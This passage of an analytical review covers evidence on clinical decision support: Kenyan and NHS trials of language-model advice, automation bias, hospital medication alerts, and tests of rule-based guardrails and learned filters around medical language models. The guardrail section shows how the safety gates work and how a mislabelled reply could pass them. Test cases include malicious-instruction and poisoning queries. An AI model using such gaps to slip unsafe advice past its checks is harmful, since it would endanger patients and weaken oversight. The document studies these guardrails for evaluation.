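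Officers with the tool wrote better notes. The panel was more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. Part of that gain may come from the model's own text, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear improvement in the choice of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

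Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult until days before the trial, and any good habits they had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial also added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the tool, whereas the quality study's results improved only once Penda started coaching.

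### A thousand red flags

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red flags from the trial and rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. That is far better than the usual record of medication alerts, but it isn't quite a positive predictive value, because advice to record a patient's temperature, for example, is safe and appropriate even if the missing reading didn't justify a pop-up.

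Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A diagram in Agweyu and colleagues' paper gives the counts for each combination of advice and response:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
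| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice and 22% of the sound advice. But they were about as likely to adopt bad advice in full (21%) as sound advice (20%). These rates are rough because only 42 cases involved unsafe or inappropriate advice.

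The panel judged the officer's decision "not justified" for 716 of the 1,000 flags. It would be easy to read this as the share of flags that officers wrongly ignored, but it covers every decision, including decisions to follow the advice:

| Officer's decision | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

Officers wrongly ignored 214 flags altogether, or 21% of the total. In more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the officer followed only part of the model's advice. In a typical case, the officer might add a missing diagnosis but leave the prescription unchanged. A hospital log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would omit this middle category, which was the largest.

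The panel accepted only 18 of the 232 outright rejections, about 8%. In the outpatient clinics that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share accepted was 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for drug interaction alerts. Kenyan officers had much less reason to reject these flags than hospital doctors have to dismiss a typical allergy alert, but they rejected nearly a quarter of them. The panel may have been too strict, because it worked from written records while the officer had the patient in the room and knew which drugs were in stock. In the earlier survey by Korom and colleagues, one officer complained of getting red flags for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient vomited everything.

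Officers fully followed 20% of the 918 flags with sound advice and followed 78% at least in part. If a guardrail caught 90% of dangerous outputs and its reviewers responded as these officers did, together they would stop between 18% and 70% of all dangerous outputs, depending on how often a partial response is enough.

### Finding a problem and solving it

A language model may correctly flag that something is wrong but misidentify the problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error using real patient records from north-west England. The model gpt-oss-120b read each patient's coded history, listed any medication problems and proposed what to do about them. An experienced clinician then assessed its output for 277 patients.

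The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients. The model had flagged all 206, along with 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. But it identified the problems completely and correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct remedy for 71 of those 121. It also correctly left 59 patients unflagged, so its output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Among patients with a problem, its output was entirely correct for 34%.

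About 94% of the flags pointed to a real problem, mainly because the researchers had selected many high-risk patients. If only 10% of patients had a problem and the error rates stayed the same, about 40% of flags would be correct.

Most of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues classified involved judgement and context. Only 25 were errors of fact, such as a mistake about what a brand of heart tablet contains. In one case, the model flagged two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as an accidental duplicate. The patient needed both because no single tablet provides 3.75 mg. A crude rule against duplicate drugs would have flagged them too. In another case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, as standard guidelines suggest, but the reviewer considered this inappropriate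 for someone in her condition.

Sometimes the model identified a real danger but recommended an unsafe response. For a 76-year-old woman with memory problems, it correctly flagged amitriptyline, which can worsen confusion, but recommended stopping the drug at once instead of reducing the dose gradually. A reviewer who followed that recommendation would remove one risk but create another. The clinician judged that most of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had acted on them, but about 8% could have caused moderate or severe harm.

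The wording of a flag therefore matters. A pharmacist who reads "stop warfarin" may not notice that this is the wrong remedy, whereas one who reads "possible interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen" has to work out what to do. Flags that state the problem and the evidence but leave the remedy open would force reviewers to think about it, though reviews would take longer.

### A reviewer who sees the answer first

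The perfect detection rate in the NHS study may reflect the model's influence on the clinician, who saw its output while judging each patient. Normand and colleagues looked for signs of this by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients flagged the first time were flagged again in 96.4% of later runs, but those not flagged at first stayed unflagged in only 62.9%.

A model that often contradicts itself can't agree consistently with an independent reviewer. From the rates at which the model contradicted itself, Normand and colleagues calculated that its agreement with an independent reviewer should have been at most about 87.8%. The clinician agreed with the model for 95.7% of patients. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as a minimum estimate of how much the model's output swayed the clinician. The estimate depends on a single reviewer, but the problem is general.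 A reviewer who first reads a report that flags no problems may search less carefully for any the model missed, so the claim that the model missed nothing is the study's least secure result.

Reviewers of a chatbot's replies face the same risk, because they read a confident answer before forming their own view. As a precaution, the pharmacist could answer a sample of questions before seeing the model's replies. This would take more time, but it would show how often the pharmacist's opinion changes after reading the reply.

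### Pharmacists with and without a model

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six hospital pharmacists in Singapore 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties. The cases contained 91 medication errors based on real ones. Each pharmacist reviewed some cases alone and others with a report from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model.

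The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the model's help. The differences between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.38). With six participants, the study could detect only a very large effect. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52% and the pharmacists with its help found 66%.

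The pharmacists must have discarded many of the model's false suggestions. Only about 35% of the problems the model raised on its own were on the experts' list. With the model's report, 57% of the problems the pharmacists raised were on the list, slightly more than the 52% without it. They had about 12 minutes for each case, much longer than a doctor spends on a pop-up, so this result fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people handle false alarms well when they have the means and the time to check.

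Dosing errors were the exception, with pharmacists finding 52% of them alone but only 43% with the model. The difference may be due to chance, but Ong and colleagues suspect that inaccurate output misled the pharmacists, and note that the model's training wasn't limited to current dosing guidelines. Dose limits are also among the easiest things to check with a fixed rule, so a service could reasonably use rules to check doses and a model for problems that depend on the patient's overall situation.

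### Following bad advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite error, known as automation bias, and accept a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, with too little checking. Some evidence from ordinary care comes from the first version of Penda's AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked the tool for advice.

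The officers had requested the advice, and nearly all of it matched local guidelines, but in 62% of the visits they changed nothing after receiving it. The reviewers considered 115 of the responses potentially harmful. Officers appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, so the final notes reflected it 58% of the time. Follow-up found no patient injured by it. In 118 visits, the model's advice reduced a risk present in the officer's first notes.

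Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, so the contrast between them doesn't establish that officers resisted good advice and accepted bad advice. In 37 of the harmful responses, the model failed to mention an important alternative diagnosis. An officer can "adopt" an omission by doing nothing, and might have missed the diagnosis without the tool. If the model gave harmful advice to prescribe a drug that the officer had already chosen, the drug would also appear in the final notes, whether or not the advice had any influence. The 58% therefore probably overstates how often the tool misled officers.

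Planting errors in a model's advice lets researchers test whether doctors follow the advice or just happen to agree with it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors from several institutions in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions.

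About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. The researchers assigned the errors at random, so they can attribute the difference to the bad advice. Twenty hours of training didn't prevent the harm, and the trial can't show whether it reduced it because there were no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

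## Whether medication alerts reduce errors and harm

Studies of medication alerts measure four different outcomes, and improvement in one doesn't guarantee improvement in the next. For example, when a doctor cancels an ibuprofen order after an alert about its interaction with warfarin, the log records the changed order but not whether the patient is better off. The patient might have taken both drugs for three days without bleeding, or a pharmacist might have caught the order an hour later.

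| Outcome | In the warfarin example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed order | The doctor cancels the ibuprofen | Ordering system's log |
| Prevented error | A dangerous combination doesn't reach the patient | Reviewers judge orders against charts |
| Prevented injury | A patient who would have bled doesn't | Reviewers look for injuries and judge their cause |
| Fewer deaths or admissions | A patient who would have died of the bleed survives | Hospital and death records |

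There is less evidence for the outcomes lower in the table. Ordering systems log changed orders automatically, but trained reviewers have to judge whether a drug caused an injury. Injuries are also rarer than errors, so a study needs many more patients to detect a change. Deaths are rarer still, and most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there. An alert could therefore prevent every death from the drug pair it warns about without visibly changing a hospital's death rate.

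### Computerised ordering in Boston

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention on prevention*, compared six units of Brigham and Women's Hospital before and after doctors began entering orders by computer. They counted serious errors that reached patients, and separated those that caused injury from those that could have but did not.

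| Uncaught serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have injured the patient | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Did injure the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| All | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About six-sevenths of the improvement came from errors that hadn't hurt anyone. The drop in injuries could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), but the study doesn't show that injuries stayed the same. Based on the p-value, the data are roughly compatible with anything from a halving of injuries to a rise of a fifth.

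The study also can't isolate the effect of alerts. Computerised ordering replaces free-form orders with structured ones, which prevents some errors before any alert appears. Errors also fell at every stage, including those after the doctor's order, so something else may have improved during the same months, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out.

The Boston study found a 55% fall in errors, but people sometimes quote the figure as a reduction in harm. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that grades hospitals on safety, states in *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) that computerised ordering can reduce harm from prescribing errors by as much as 55%. That number appears to come from the Boston study, whose result Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2026) correctly describes as a fall in errors. The factsheet also cites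 a hospital in Salt Lake City where injuries from antibiotics fell by 70% after it introduced decision support for those drugs. This result does measure injuries, but only for one narrow class of drugs.

### Small improvements across 122 trials

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. Medication alerts are only part of this total, because the trials covered any on-screen tool that steers doctors towards recommended care, including reminders to vaccinate or order a test.

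The tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the control groups, a median of 39% of patients received this care, so a typical tool would raise that to about 45%. For prescribing alone, the improvement was 4.4 points.

Thirty trials also reported yes-or-no patient outcomes, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding or dying. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

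A small change in prescribing should produce a very small change in injuries. As a rough example, if a tool spares 4.4% of patients a drug that would injure 2% of those who take it, injuries fall by 0.044 × 0.02, or about 9 per 10,000 patients. If 2% of all patients would otherwise suffer any injury, a trial would need roughly 400,000 patients in each of two groups to detect that reduction reliably. The two groups together would have two-thirds as many patients as all 122 trials combined. The lack of a clear effect on patients in these trials is therefore only weak evidence that the alerts don't affect injuries.

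Results also varied widely around the average. In a quarter of the trials, care improved by 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues couldn't explain most of the variation. Tools that made doctors give a reason for declining the advice improved care by 4.8 points more than tools that didn't, and tools that let doctors carry out the advice from the prompt did 4.4 points better than the rest. These comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the tools may explain the results. Only 17 of the 122 trials tested tools designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind, and the apparent benefit of doing so (1.7 points) could be due to chance.

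An older review of 55 randomised trials, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, also found benefits to care more often than benefits to patient outcomes. There was a benefit in 52% of the 48 trials that measured how doctors delivered care, and in 31% of the 36 that measured patient outcomes, which were mostly indirect ones such as test results.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

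A different kind of study tests whether the software gives a warning at all. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that the Leapfrog Group runs for American hospitals. Staff enter fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into the hospital's live record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records every warning or block. Experts based almost all of the dangerous orders on real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose software flags too many of them.

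The average hospital's software caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. Simple checks did much better than those that need facts about the patient. In 2018, hospitals caught 98% of orders that conflicted with a recorded allergy, but only 33% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis. The hospitals volunteered for the test, so the national average was probably lower.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the rule base was the problem. Two of the researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the Medi-Span database. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals using it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019.

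| Dangerous orders caught, 2018 | Medi-Span with every alert on | Average hospital using Medi-Span |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Conflicts with a diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78% |
| Could kill the patient | 100% | 81% |

The database contained nearly all the necessary rules, so most of the gap arose in the hospitals. Some had probably switched off alerts because showing every possible one would constantly interrupt doctors. Others lacked the data the rules required. For example, most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the record, so a rule against drugs that harm a fetus often can't trigger an alert.

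Recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues, but they vary widely even between hospitals with the same owner, record software and drug database. In the 2024 test, one group's 16 hospitals scored between 26% and 89%. Leapfrog reports that 90% of hospitals met its standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018, but a hospital can meet that standard by catching 60% of the dangerous orders, provided its staff enter at least 85% of medication orders by computer.

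A warning counts as a catch in this test even if doctors would dismiss it, so the score doesn't measure whether warnings change orders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?*, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, said only that "hopefully" the systems were also catching errors that could harm real patients.

Some evidence suggests that medication alerts reduce errors and harm. Co and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point rise in a hospital's score on a test of its medication software was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, took the study as reassurance that systems that pass the test prevent errors. But 43% is too large to be the effect of the alerts alone. If it were, the rise in the average score between 2009 and 2018 would have eliminated nearly three-quarters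 of preventable drug injuries in the hospitals tested. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with well-configured software also have better pharmacists, training and procedures.

### Recent randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid that problem, and several recent ones tracked what happened to patients as well as whether doctors changed their orders. Two concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that some common drugs can worsen. The first, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested alerts about the condition itself in six hospitals. According to the NHS summary, which covers 6,030 patients, kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the others.

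According to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025), the researchers suspected that an alert should be tied to an action. So in the second trial, a pop-up named a drug the patient was taking that might be worsening the kidney injury. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Automated, medication-targeted alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, report that the same combined outcome occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Doctors stopped significantly more of the drugs with the alert, according to Zoler, in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*.

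The benefit was clear only for patients on proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, and not for those on ibuprofen and similar painkillers. The slides suggest this is because doctors already tended to stop the painkillers when a patient's kidneys failed, but rarely thought to stop the acid reducers. An alert can help only if the doctor wouldn't have acted without it. This finding comes from one subgroup of one trial and needs confirmation, but it implies that rule authors should look for dangers clinicians overlook, not just serious ones.

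A Dutch trial tested whether showing only the most relevant interaction alerts would make prescribing safer. Nine intensive care units switched, one after another, to software that warned only of drug combinations considered high-risk there. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports 12% fewer such combinations per 1,000 drug administrations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that, among the 9,887 patients, stays in intensive care were shorter and doctors properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the overall result combines the effect of removing less relevant alerts in those units with the effect of introducing relevant ones in the other four.

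In *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, Lauffenburger and colleagues (2026) tried to get doctors to stop risky drugs that patients were already taking, namely sedatives and anticholinergics, which can cause confusion in older people. They randomly assigned 201 primary care doctors in Massachusetts to usual care or one of two kinds of prompt. According to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2026), the researchers chose these two from a larger set tested in an earlier trial at a different health system.

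One prompt asked the doctor at a first visit to start discussing whether to stop the drug, then sent a reminder at the second visit. The other encouraged stopping at the first visit and followed up with a message four weeks later.

| | Discussion first | Reminder after four weeks | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose doctor stopped or tapered a drug | 36.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| Patients who died | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

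Both prompts changed prescribing by more than the average tool in the review by Kwan and colleagues. The 3.9% death rate in one prompt group represents about 14 people, compared with about 7 in the usual-care group, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The other prompt group had the lowest death rate and the most changed prescriptions, which makes it less likely that stopping the drugs caused the extra deaths. But the trial was far too small to show whether the prompts made patients safer.

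In a trial in five Canadian care homes, staff received electronic reports that identified drugs their residents might do better without. Residents became significantly more likely to have a drug stopped, according to Consultant360. But falls were also more frequent in the intervention group, according to Drug Topics (2025), although preventing falls is a common reason for stopping such drugs. Measuring only changed prescriptions would have missed this increase. The homes introduced the reports in stages, so the period with reports came later than the period without them, and residents who were older and frailer by then might have fallen more anyway.

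### Guideline adherence at Penda

After Penda Health introduced its decision trees, guideline adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, a much larger increase than most tools in these trials produced. But the 40% is a national figure, not a control group's, and Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the trees.

The measure covers only the care addressed by specific national guidelines. If the trees applied to 30% of visits, for example, a 50-point rise in those visits would improve care in 15% of all visits and leave the 70% not covered by the trees unchanged. Korom and colleagues write that officers still had significant gaps in history taking, diagnosis and patient management.

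The later study of AI Consult gives an idea of how large those gaps were. Some five years after Penda introduced the trees, about 57% of visits by officers without AI Consult still contained a treatment error. That figure covers the whole treatment plan, so Penda could follow its written rules more than 90% of the time and still make frequent mistakes in everything else.

### Whether ignored alerts are useless alerts

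Medication alerts can be useful even though clinicians override most of them, because the benefit depends on what the heeded alerts prevent. Suppose a rule fires 1,000 times a year and doctors override it 980 times. If one of the other 20 orders would have killed the patient, the rule is well worth the few hours that doctors spend dismissing it.

Weingart, Simchowitz, Padolsky and colleagues (2009) tried to estimate the benefit of medication alerts for 2,321 clinicians in Massachusetts who used the same electronic prescribing system in the first half of 2006. They noted that clinicians in outpatient care override as many as 91% of interaction alerts. An expert panel judged how likely each common alert was to prevent an injury, and how bad the injury would have been. By its estimates, the alerts that clinicians accepted prevented 402 injuries, 49 of them potentially serious, and perhaps three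 deaths.

That is one injury prevented for every 331 alerts. If each alert took ten seconds, clinicians spent about 55 minutes per injury prevented, or seven and a half hours per potentially serious one. Many hospitals would accept that. However, the panel estimated the number of injuries prevented rather than observing them, and its estimate of 402 has a range of 133 to 846. The panel may also have credited the software with changes that a pharmacist would have made anyway.

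A tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented. If that tenth is a share of all alerts shown, one injury was prevented for about every 55 of these alerts, compared with one for about every 745 of the others. Weingart and colleagues recommend suppressing the low-value alerts. Suppressing all of the other nine-tenths would give up 40% of the benefit, unless clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

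In intensive care, alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors there override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors heed about 10 and appear to override about 76 appropriately and 14 inappropriately. The Dutch trial, also in intensive care, reduced dangerous drug combinations by showing only the high-risk alerts.

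Other evidence can show that an alert is useless. In the Alabama study of allergy alerts, Masud and colleagues found that in 56% of cases the patient received the same drug again under a new order. Doctors would be unlikely to keep prescribing it if it had caused a serious reaction. This repeat prescribing is a much better reason to suppress an alert than the hospital's 98.9% override rate, which may partly reflect habit.

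### Errors and delays that the software adds

Any benefit must be weighed against the harm the software causes. The near-hard stop in Philadelphia delayed treatment that four patients needed. At UCSF, the ordering software turned a correction into a 39-fold overdose. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found several cases in which poorly designed record systems led to medication errors.

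The Boston researchers saw this problem in a follow-up study. After doctors began ordering by computer, the rate of dangerous orders that staff intercepted rose from 15.8 to 31.3 per 1,000 patient-days, and then to 59.4 in the next period. Nearly all of them were dosing errors with potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if a patient gets too much. Staff caught them only because they were still checking the computer's orders. After the hospital redesigned the ordering screen, those errors disappeared and the rate of intercepted errors fell to 0.5.

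Redesigning the order screen can also prevent errors without an alert. Co and colleagues describe hospitals that let doctors order vincristine, a cancer drug, only as an injection or infusion into a vein, because injecting it into the spinal fluid is usually fatal. Doctors don't have to read or dismiss anything, and the restriction works every time unless someone finds a way around the order screen.

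Software can also do harm by making doctors less careful about orders it doesn't flag. Suppose doctors stop half of all dangerous orders without software. Their hospital then installs software that flags 75% of dangerous orders, and doctors act on 60% of those flags. If they also stop 30% of the dangerous orders that aren't flagged, they stop 52.5% in total (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3), slightly more than before. If they rely on the software completely and stop none of the unflagged orders, the total falls to 45%, and patients would have been safer without the software. These numbers are invented, except for the 75%, which is close to hospitals' recent scores on the Leapfrog test.

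## Tests of fixed rules around language models

Few studies have put fixed rules around a language model and counted the violations that remained. The most detailed is *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, by Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) of Duke University. They ran the same fifteen rules around five language models, from small free ones to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured how often the results still broke a rule.

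### The safety card and the five gates

The rules rely heavily on a safety card that the model fills in with each reply. The card has seven fields: the kind of action the reply takes, the model's confidence, missing information, whether the case needs escalation, risk flags, the tools used, and the ID of the patient whose record the model opened. The kinds of action run from A0 to A7, with higher numbers for more clinical actions. General education is A2, a treatment recommendation is A6, and a diagnosis is A7.

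The software runs five groups of checks, or gates, in a fixed order:

- Format (one rule). The card must be complete and valid.
- Authority (three rules). A reply to a patient may not be a treatment recommendation or a diagnosis. Advice to seek care must contain one of 14 listed phrases. The reply may not include a dose, prescribing language or a firm diagnosis if the card describes it as something milder.
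- Completeness (four rules). If the card lists missing information, the reply may not recommend treatment. The other rules cover low confidence, contradictory facts and outdated data.
- Tools (two rules). The patient identifier must match the current patient. A treatment recommendation or diagnosis needs at least one source that the model looked up.
- Consistency (four rules). The software compares replies to two versions of the same case. If the second version contains less information, for example, the advice may not become more specific. This gate works only when such a pair exists.

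The verdict is allow, repair, block or escalate. A wrong patient identifier leads to an immediate block, because an action on the wrong patient's record may be irreversible. Most other violations lead to a repair. The fifteenth rule allows at most two repairs, and if both fail, the verdict becomes "escalate". After a block or an escalation, the user gets a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider".

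### One reply in the repair loop

Suppose the patient with the sore knee asks for a painkiller, and the model replies, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day." The model's card labels this general education. A text pattern in the authority gate finds the dose, which doesn't fit that label. The verdict is "repair", and the software sends the model instructions to correct the violation. The model keeps the sentence but relabels it as a treatment recommendation, which fails because the reader is a patient. On the last permitted repair, it writes, "A pharmacist can tell you which painkiller is safe with your other medicines," and the reply passes. If the model had included the dose again, the patient would have received the fixed message.

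The dose, rather than the warfarin, triggered the repair. None of the fifteen rules compares one drug with another. If the model had written "ibuprofen usually works well for knee pain" and called it general education, the reply would probably have passed.

### A weak model and a strong one

Wu and colleagues tested each model on 200 synthetic cases, 25 for each of eight kinds of failure, such as missed emergencies, medication errors and obedience to malicious instructions. Experts wrote ten cases of each kind, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 expanded them into variants. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small free model from Alibaba, and for Sonnet 4.5. "Recovery prompts" are extra instructions that help the model produce a valid card.

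| Guardrail | Qwen: violations reaching the user | Qwen: answers delivered | Sonnet: violations reaching the user | Sonnet: answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 100% | 11.0% | 100% |
| Block only | 3.0% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 89.5% |
| Repair | 3.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Repair with recovery prompts | 2.5% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 98.5% |

Both models end up with few violations, but Qwen's count is low because about half of its answers were withheld. The violation rate also makes Qwen look better because it counts the fixed messages as safe outputs. Five of the 200 outputs (2.5%) broke a rule, but if all five were among the 103 answers that users received, the rate for those answers was about 5%.

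The fixed message is based on the assumption that a clinician will take over, but no clinicians took part in this test. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day and five minutes of staff time per case, Qwen's 48.5% would mean about 400 hours of work a day, while Sonnet's 0.5% would mean about four. A real service would have a smaller share of dangerous cases than this test, so both estimates of hours are probably too high, but the gap between the models would remain large.

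The researchers also scored the outputs without handover, so that users would receive the model's last output. Qwen's violation rate was 49.5% with recovery prompts, and Sonnet's was 0.0% with ordinary repair. The rates were similar in a second set of 200 cases based on real hospital records, at 44.0% for Qwen and 1.5% for Sonnet.

Much of the difference came from the models' ability to correct themselves. Repairs succeeded in 5 of 103 attempts for Qwen and 21 of 22 for Sonnet. Qwen often produced a malformed card, and the repair step works only on valid cards.

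Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' success at repair predicts their violation rates without handover, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is an exception. It succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs, yet 34.5% of its outputs broke a rule without handover. Meditron, a medical model, succeeded in fewer than half of its repairs, but its rate was only 13.0%. Llama's rate is probably high because the guardrail blocked 69 of its outputs immediately, without trying to repair them. Only a wrong patient identifier triggers such a block. Since the identifier is a field on the card, some of these blocks may reflect badly completed forms rather than dangerous actions.

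### What counts as a violation

These rates measure how often outputs break the rules that the guardrail enforces. A guardrail that withholds every output that breaks its rules will have rates close to zero, whatever the quality of the medical advice. One that replaced every answer with the fixed message would probably have rates just as low. The few violations that reached users may have come from three consistency rules that only mark an output for later review, although the paper's main text doesn't give this explanation.

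The results without handover have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues also report a "strict" rate, which counts withheld outputs as violations. In 11 of the 15 comparisons on the synthetic cases, this rate equals the rate without handover, so "unsafe" in this study nearly always means that the guardrail would have withheld the output.

Some violations have little to do with medicine. The format rule alone fired 88 times on Qwen's 200 synthetic cases. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 examples of completed safety cards, its violation rate on new cases rose from 23.8% to 40.8% because it had stopped producing valid cards. Training on another 400 examples of correct formatting lowered the rate to 7.1%. The researchers reported that the model's clinical reasoning stayed intact when the formatting broke, so the violation rate can change greatly without a change in the advice.

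In a test on HealthBench Hard, OpenAI's set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, the original Llama 3.1 8B had no violations with the guardrail, but this perfect score meant little because only 9.8% of its answers reached the user. Scores in this test on the benchmark's physician-written criteria ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 out of 1.

Blocking alone can't account for the improvement over the unguarded model in the largest test, on 2,935 cases from three American hospital systems. Without the guardrail, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of cases. With the block-only version, which makes no repairs, no violations reached the user, but it withheld only 8.7% of outputs. Either the model wrote different answers when the guardrail was on, perhaps because it had different instructions, or the scoring changed. The main text doesn't explain this gap of 16.2 percentage points, which is almost two-thirds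 of the improvement.

The 2,935 cases also came from only 645 patient encounters, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Other tests also define correctness circularly. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates software that decides when a healthcare agent should hand a case to a person. A single author wrote the correct answers, and the paper states that its accuracy figures measure agreement with the study's policy, not clinical correctness. Even by that policy, the software escalated 7–17% of cases unnecessarily.

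### One physician's review

Wu and colleagues got some evidence independent of the rules from an emergency physician, who reviewed 50 cases from the test of Llama 3.1 70B with ordinary repair. The physician did not know the guardrail's verdicts.

| | Delivered answers | Withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 30 | 20 |
| Text the physician saw | The model's answer | The fixed message |
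| Potentially harmful | 5 | 0 |

Two of the five harmful answers could have been catastrophic. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, including a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The rules don't test for such errors, so the answers passed every gate. The guardrail's measured violation rate in the same test was 0.0%.

A rough best-case estimate of the guardrail's sensitivity, meaning the share of dangerous outputs it made safe, is about a third. This assumes that the 8.7% of outputs flagged in the block-only run were all dangerous and all made safe, and that a sixth of the delivered answers were also dangerous, as in the physician's sample. That sample had only 30 answers, so the true share of dangerous ones could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, which would put the best-case sensitivity between a fifth and just over a half.

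The physician rated all 20 withheld cases as lacking critical information. This was inevitable because a message telling someone to consult a healthcare provider contains no medical information. The physician never saw the answers that the guardrail withheld, so the review can't show whether they were dangerous or good.

The review also relied on one doctor's opinion of one model's answers, and a second doctor might have disagreed about several of them. It shows that an answer can follow all fifteen rules and still be dangerous, but not whether the guardrail reduced harm, because nobody rated the same model's answers without it.

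### Filters that learn what to block

Learned guardrails work much better against some kinds of danger than others. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested two filters for users' questions alongside Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. The high-risk questions ask for help with acts such as covert poisoning or lethal overdoses, and the harmless ones come from a medical licensing exam.

| Filter | Blocked, of 1,100 high-risk queries | Blocked, of 1,000 harmless questions |
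|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 1,085 | 74 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 1,044 | 53 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 1,063 | 38 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 506 | 2 |

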